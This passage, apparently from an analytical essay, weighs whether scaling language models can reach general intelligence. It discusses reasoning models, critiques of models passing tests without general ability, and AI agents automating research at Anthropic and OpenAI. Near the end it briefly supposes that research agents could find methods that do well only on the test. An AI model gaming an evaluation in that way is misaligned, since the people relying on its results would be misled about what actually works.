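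| Planning and carrying out long tasks | Partly reached, mostly for software | Reasoning models, tools and practice on tasks with checkable results |
| Intuitive physics from video | Well below people on IntPhys 2 in 2025 | |
| Continual learning from ordinary use | Not reached | |

These examples aren't a fair sample, because people remember confident predictions that failed. Optimists have also been wrong. The forum post about Hassabis cites Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code within about six months, which did not happen even at Anthropic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Amodei was too early, but a sceptic who expected it never to happen would have been further off.

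Whether the sceptics were right about reasoning depends on how we classify reinforcement learning on chains of thought. If scaling means training a larger model on more text to predict the next token, this method was new. DeepSeek made a model much better at mathematics by rewarding correct answers, without making it larger. Khoja and Hiscott therefore call the first reasoning models a standard breakthrough.

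If scaling means spending more computing power on general methods, as in Sutton's bitter lesson, reasoning models are a good example. Reinforcement learning and chains of thought both already existed, and no one had to write down rules of mathematics. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that scaling, as he uses the word, also involves innovation. Under a definition that broad, almost any successful method could count as scaling.

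Pretraining at scale also made the new method possible. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, so a much weaker model would have learned very little from it.

The sceptics were therefore right that predicting text would not be enough by itself, but wrong if they thought that reasoning required abandoning language models. Reasoning models are only one case, but they fit Hassabis's expectations better than LeCun's. Someone who now says that scaling will or won't solve continual learning should specify in advance which changes to training would count as scaling, because otherwise both sides will be able to say the result proved them right.

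### Tests passed by narrow systems

Many critics reply that AI has passed these tests without gaining the general ability the tests were meant to measure. Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* gives the example of the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing one, and the contestant does better by switching. Language models often gave the usual answer, to switch, even when the problem had been altered so that this answer made no sense. According to the book, developers corrected such failures one at a time, but the models still failed on slightly different versions. The book says more than 25,000 people work full time reviewing these failures and writing better answers.

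Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, calls AI models' dependence on people "anthropogenic debt". People choose the problem, put it in a form the model can handle, design the network and supply the data. He thinks this leaves the model only simple computations. A forum post from November 2025, *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, argues that general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly, not a large set of skills learned inefficiently. The post puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at less than one in 1,000.

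If developers had only corrected failures one by one, models should still do badly on new variations. This was true of many models in 2023 but is less true of the newest ones. GPT-5.5 did not lose accuracy when researchers retold counting problems as stories, and GPT-6 Astra learned private games that it could not have memorized. Astra also usually needed fewer actions than people, which is a reason to doubt the forum post's extreme confidence. The post's point about inefficient training remains valid.

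Roitblat's objection, that AI systems rely on people to define their problems, is harder to dismiss. An ARC-AGI-3 player relies on people somewhat less because it has to work out the goal itself. But people still made sure that every game had a goal, only a few controls and an easy first level. The managers of a company with falling sales get no such help and first have to decide what the problem is. Scientists face the same difficulty, so having AI systems do research would be a good test of the objection. If they did it well, they might also find the missing methods themselves.

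### AI systems as discoverers

AI companies already use their models for a large part of their own research. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. These estimates need outside confirmation because they rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

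These figures mostly concern carrying out research, but a breakthrough also requires someone to recognize a promising question and judge whether the answer is good. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

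Two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors may have been stricter than other reviewers about work that differed from their own. The study also didn't include GPT-6 Astra. Still, the result fits METR's finding in November that none of the AI evaluations its models designed were useful. In both cases, the models could do a lot of technical work but did not produce research that experts valued.

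AI agents could speed up a breakthrough without making it themselves. Suppose engineering takes half the time in a research project, and agents do it ten times as fast while the other work takes as long as before. The project then takes 55% of the original time, so researchers can try about 1.8 times as many ideas in the same period. Making the agents even faster would help little, since even instant engineering would only double the pace. To speed up research further, the agents would also have to choose better ideas or need fewer experiments.

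Continual learning is a fairly promising problem for this kind of help because researchers can measure part of it automatically. An agent could propose a training method, teach a small model 20 facts and test what it had forgotten, without human judgment. It could repeat this thousands of times, as AlphaProof did with proofs. But a method that works for 20 facts in a small model may fail in a large one after six months of use, and faster engineering would not shorten a six-month trial. Agents might also find methods that do well only on the test, so people would still have to judge which results deserved a longer trial.

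If such a search succeeded, present methods would have been enough to find the breakthrough that AGI needed. A researcher who told AAAI that scaling was unlikely to produce AGI and one who said the opposite could then both claim to have been right.
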